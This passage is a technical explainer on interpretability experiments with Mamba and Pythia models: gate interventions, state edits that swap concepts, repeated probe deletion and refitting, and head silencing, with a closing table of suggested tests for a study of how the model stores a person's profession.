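Yarden and colleagues intervened on what the layers write rather than on the finished state. In the phone-number task, they recorded the gates at the ten digits of the requested number, with and without the word "target" marking the entry. When they reran the unmarked prompt with the gates from the marked one, accuracy rose nearly to the level of marked prompts. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on marked prompts to the unmarked level.

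In the 8-billion-parameter model, this replaces 71,680 gate values (ten tokens, 56 layers and 128 heads) and leaves the text unchanged. It can both lower and raise accuracy, and general damage might explain the fall but not the rise.

Multiplying the same gates by a constant had even larger effects. With a large enough factor, the model answered almost perfectly, while a factor below 1 could bring accuracy close to zero. The state can therefore hold a ten-digit number through the rest of the list if the layers write it strongly enough. This method isn't a practical remedy, because the researchers had to specify which ten tokens mattered.

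Yarden and colleagues looked for the layers responsible by copying the gates in the first layer only, then in the first two, and so on. Accuracy rose in small steps over the early and middle layers, so no single layer was decisive. They repeated the test by copying each layer's whole input at the ten digits, which changes everything the layer computes from it, including the gates. The results were similar, which suggests that the gates account for most of the effect in those layers. These include some early layers where the gates lag behind the relevance that probes find in the residual stream.

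These experiments are good evidence that the model uses what it writes at the phone number's ten digits. They are less direct evidence about the state probes, which read professions rather than phone numbers. A researcher could test whether the model also uses the stored profession by scaling the gates at the word "architect" in steps and measuring both the probe's score and the accuracy of the model's answers. If it does, both should rise as the gates write more strongly.

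### Editing one concept in the state

Wang and Reid made a narrower change. They used the Jacobian lens to find a direction in the state for each of two words, such as "Canada" and "Brazil", and then edited the state to replace one with the other. If *a* and *b* are the two directions, each of length 1, their edit is

$$x' = x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

where *x* is the flattened state. With perpendicular directions, a state that contains 3 units of "Canada" and 1 unit of "Brazil" changes to 0 and 4.

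The absolute value matters because these amounts can be negative. An older method exchanges the two amounts, so a state with −2 units of "Canada" and 5 of "Brazil" would change to 5 and −2, which moves it away from "Brazil". The new edit changes the same state to −4 and 7, which moves it towards "Brazil".

The researchers tested the edit with prompts such as "Name a country". For that prompt, the unedited model answered "Canada", and its ten most likely words did not include "Brazil". They counted an edit as successful if the new word entered the top five. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, editing only the state succeeded in 258 of 335 cases. Random edits of the same size never succeeded, and neither did the reverse of the edit.

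The exchange method succeeded in only 1 of the 335 cases, although it used the same directions. An edit can therefore fail because of how the researcher changed the state, even if the direction affects the model. The successful method also made edits of a different size, so the comparison doesn't show that it works better when the edits are the same size.

The harder test required the model to *use* the new concept. One question needed Albert Einstein's first name, and the researchers replaced Einstein with Isaac Newton. The right answer was then "Isaac", not "Newton". Each model had 90 such questions:

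| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Requested answer after editing the state | Requested answer after editing the state and the residual stream | Edited concept itself after editing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 2 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 74 |

One of the requested answers that each model gave after a state edit was the same as its answer without the edit. The models answered fewer than a third of the original questions correctly, so even a perfect edit might not have succeeded much more often than that. By this standard, 16 requested answers is a substantial number for Mamba-3, and 2 is very few for Mamba-2.

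In Mamba-3, editing the residual stream along with the state destroyed the effect. In one case, the researchers replaced "elephant" with "snake" in a question about the animal's equivalent of a nose. When they edited only the state, the model answered "tongue", as it should. When they edited both, the stronger intervention made it name the concept, "snake", instead of answering the question about it.

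The lens selects directions that tend to raise a word's score in the model's output, so adding one should often make the model produce that word. Producing the word is therefore weak evidence that the model normally retrieves the concept from that direction. For the profession study, a better test would be to replace "architect" with "lawyer" in the state and ask the model whether Nora Field works with blueprints or contracts. The edit should change the answer for Nora but not for another person.

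Wang and Reid also tried removing concepts by deleting up to ten lens directions from each state at every token in the middle half of Mamba-2's layers. The model still gave all 37 answers it had previously got right. It may not have needed the concepts from the state, or enough information about them may have remained in other directions.

### Refitting the probe after deletion

The usual way to test whether a model depends on what a probe reads is to delete the probe's direction. If *w* is that direction, with length 1, the researcher replaces each vector *h* with

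$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

and measures how much worse the model performs. A large loss is supposed to mean that the model needs the information, and no loss that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the information.

Jiang tested this assumption by fitting a new probe after the deletion. In a four-layer Mamba trained on parity, the original probe was right 98.7% of the time and the new one 98.8%. In a Transformer trained to count open brackets, both probes were right every time, although the deletion had reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by close to a third.

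Suppose a network stores the profession twice, as (1, 1) for architects and (−1, −1) for lawyers, and the probe reads only the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe fails, but a new one can still tell the professions apart perfectly by reading the second number.

Deleting one of two numbers that store the profession affects the model only if later layers use that number. The model then fails even though the other number still stores the profession. If the later layers use the other number, nothing changes, even though the model depends on the profession. A large drop in performance therefore shows that the model relies on the deleted direction, but not that the information is gone. If performance doesn't drop, the test shows only that the model can manage without that direction.

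Jiang therefore repeated the deletion. After each one, a new probe finds the best remaining direction, and the procedure deletes that too, until no linear probe does better than chance or the limit on deletions is reached. The model then runs with all of these directions removed. Deleting many directions can damage a model whatever they contain, so the comparison is with a random subspace of the same size. Jiang reports the relative loss,

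$$\frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

which is 0 if the model is unaffected and 1 if it falls to chance.

These results are for two pretrained models after fine-tuning. Both models have a residual stream of 768 numbers, and the procedure could delete at most 256 directions.

| Task | Model | Loss after deleting the probes' directions | Loss after deleting random directions | New probe's accuracy afterwards |
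|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (chance 50%) | Mamba, 130 million parameters | 0.89 | 0.013 | 63.5% |
| Parity (chance 50%) | Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.71 | 0.024 | 53.8% |
| Open brackets (chance 9.1%) | Mamba, 130 million parameters | 0.71 | 0.103 | 49.2% |
| Open brackets (chance 9.1%) | Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.92 | 0.418 | 42.0% |

Repeated deletion indicates that Mamba uses the information the probe reads on parity. Deleting a single direction removed only 0.02% of the model's above-chance accuracy, which alone would have suggested that it did not use the information. The evidence is weaker on brackets, especially for Pythia, because removing a random third of the residual stream already does a lot of damage.

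The last column shows that the deletion was incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 combinations of model, task and training run reached chance within the limit, so complete deletion might have caused larger losses. The losses also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

Deleting 23 directions from the last layer of one of the smaller Mamba models left a new probe with 51.4% accuracy on parity, where chance is 50%, but the model still solved the task. Only a normalisation step and the output layer come after that point, so the vector probably still contained the answer in a form that the linear probe could not read. Repeated deletion removes what linear probes can find, which may not be everything the model can use.

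Jiang did these tests on the residual stream. In a recurrent state of a million numbers, deleting the 20 directions a fixed probe reads could leave most of the information about the profession available to the model's lookup, which uses a different key for each name.

In a Mamba-2 head, the value side of the 64-by-128 matrix is a better target. The differences between the average value vectors of 20 professions span at most 19 of the 64 value dimensions. Removing those 19 dimensions from every column of the matrix would delete the differences under any key. Because this removes 30% of the value dimensions, the test needs a comparison with removing 19 random ones. The researcher should then refit both the fixed probe and the key lookup to check that the profession is gone.

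### Similar probe results with different effects

The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where the model is most sensitive to deletion. In Jiang's 24-layer Mamba, the bracket probe was most accurate after the last layer, at 99.0%, but deleting its direction there removed only 0.7% of the above-chance accuracy. Four layers earlier, the same kind of deletion removed 46.3%. Because these were single deletions, they measure how fragile each layer's format is rather than whether the model depends on the information.

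Individual heads can differ in the same way. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied heads whose gates open widely at the marker that begins a text. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, about 5% of the heads responded strongly to this marker but not to line breaks, punctuation or ordinary words. The "probe" here is the average gate value for each kind of token, not a trained classifier, and it doesn't read a stored fact.

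Silencing the output of these specialised heads greatly worsened the model's predictions for the first eight tokens of a text. Across the conditions tested, the loss rose by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, which means the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 4.5 to 1,500. Jiang and Zhang then selected the same number of heads by a different measure of activation. The two sets of 254 heads shared only 13, and silencing the second set worsened the predictions at least as much. The effect of silencing the first set therefore doesn't show that those heads are *the* mechanism for handling the start of a text.

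Heads with similar gate patterns were not interchangeable either. About 35% of the heads responded to both the start marker and line breaks in much the same way, but silencing them did not reproduce the effects of silencing the specialised heads.

Jiang and Zhang's probe measured the part of the gates that depends on the current token. Changing that part raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats, and the large effects appeared only when they silenced the heads' output. The heads they found with the probe were important, but not because of the signal it measured.

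This result is compatible with the gate experiments on phone numbers, where changing the gates at ten tokens could make recall succeed or fail. The two studies changed gates at different tokens and measured different outcomes. A gate can have little effect on predictions at the start of a text and still determine whether a particular phone number enters the state.

Silencing the specialised heads also reduced the model's score from 30 out of 30 to 0 on a test of finding one fact in 1,024 tokens of text. This is not good evidence that these heads stored the fact, because the researchers chose them for their response to the start marker, and damage this large could disrupt the model's processing in general. In the profession study, swapping the heads' states between the architect and lawyer runs would be a better test, because it would leave the heads working and change only what they hold.

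### Combining the probe with an intervention

The most useful intervention for the profession study is the swap between matched prompts. In the table, the swap counts as having an effect if it moves the answer towards the other prompt's profession more than a control swap between prompts with the same profession does.

| Probe on the state | Effect of the swap | Most likely interpretation | Next test |
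|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Yes | The state holds the profession and the model uses it, though perhaps not in the form that the probe reads | Delete what the probe reads, refit the probe, and compare the loss with a random deletion of the same size |
| Decodable | No | The model does not retrieve this copy, or it has another copy elsewhere | Swap all the other layers instead, and include the attention cache in a hybrid |
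| Not decodable | Yes | The state holds the profession in a form that the probe misses | Try the key lookup, more training prompts and a small nonlinear probe |
| Not decodable | No | There is no evidence that this layer holds the profession, but a faint or duplicate copy remains possible | Plant a known signal to find the probe's limit, and swap several layers together |
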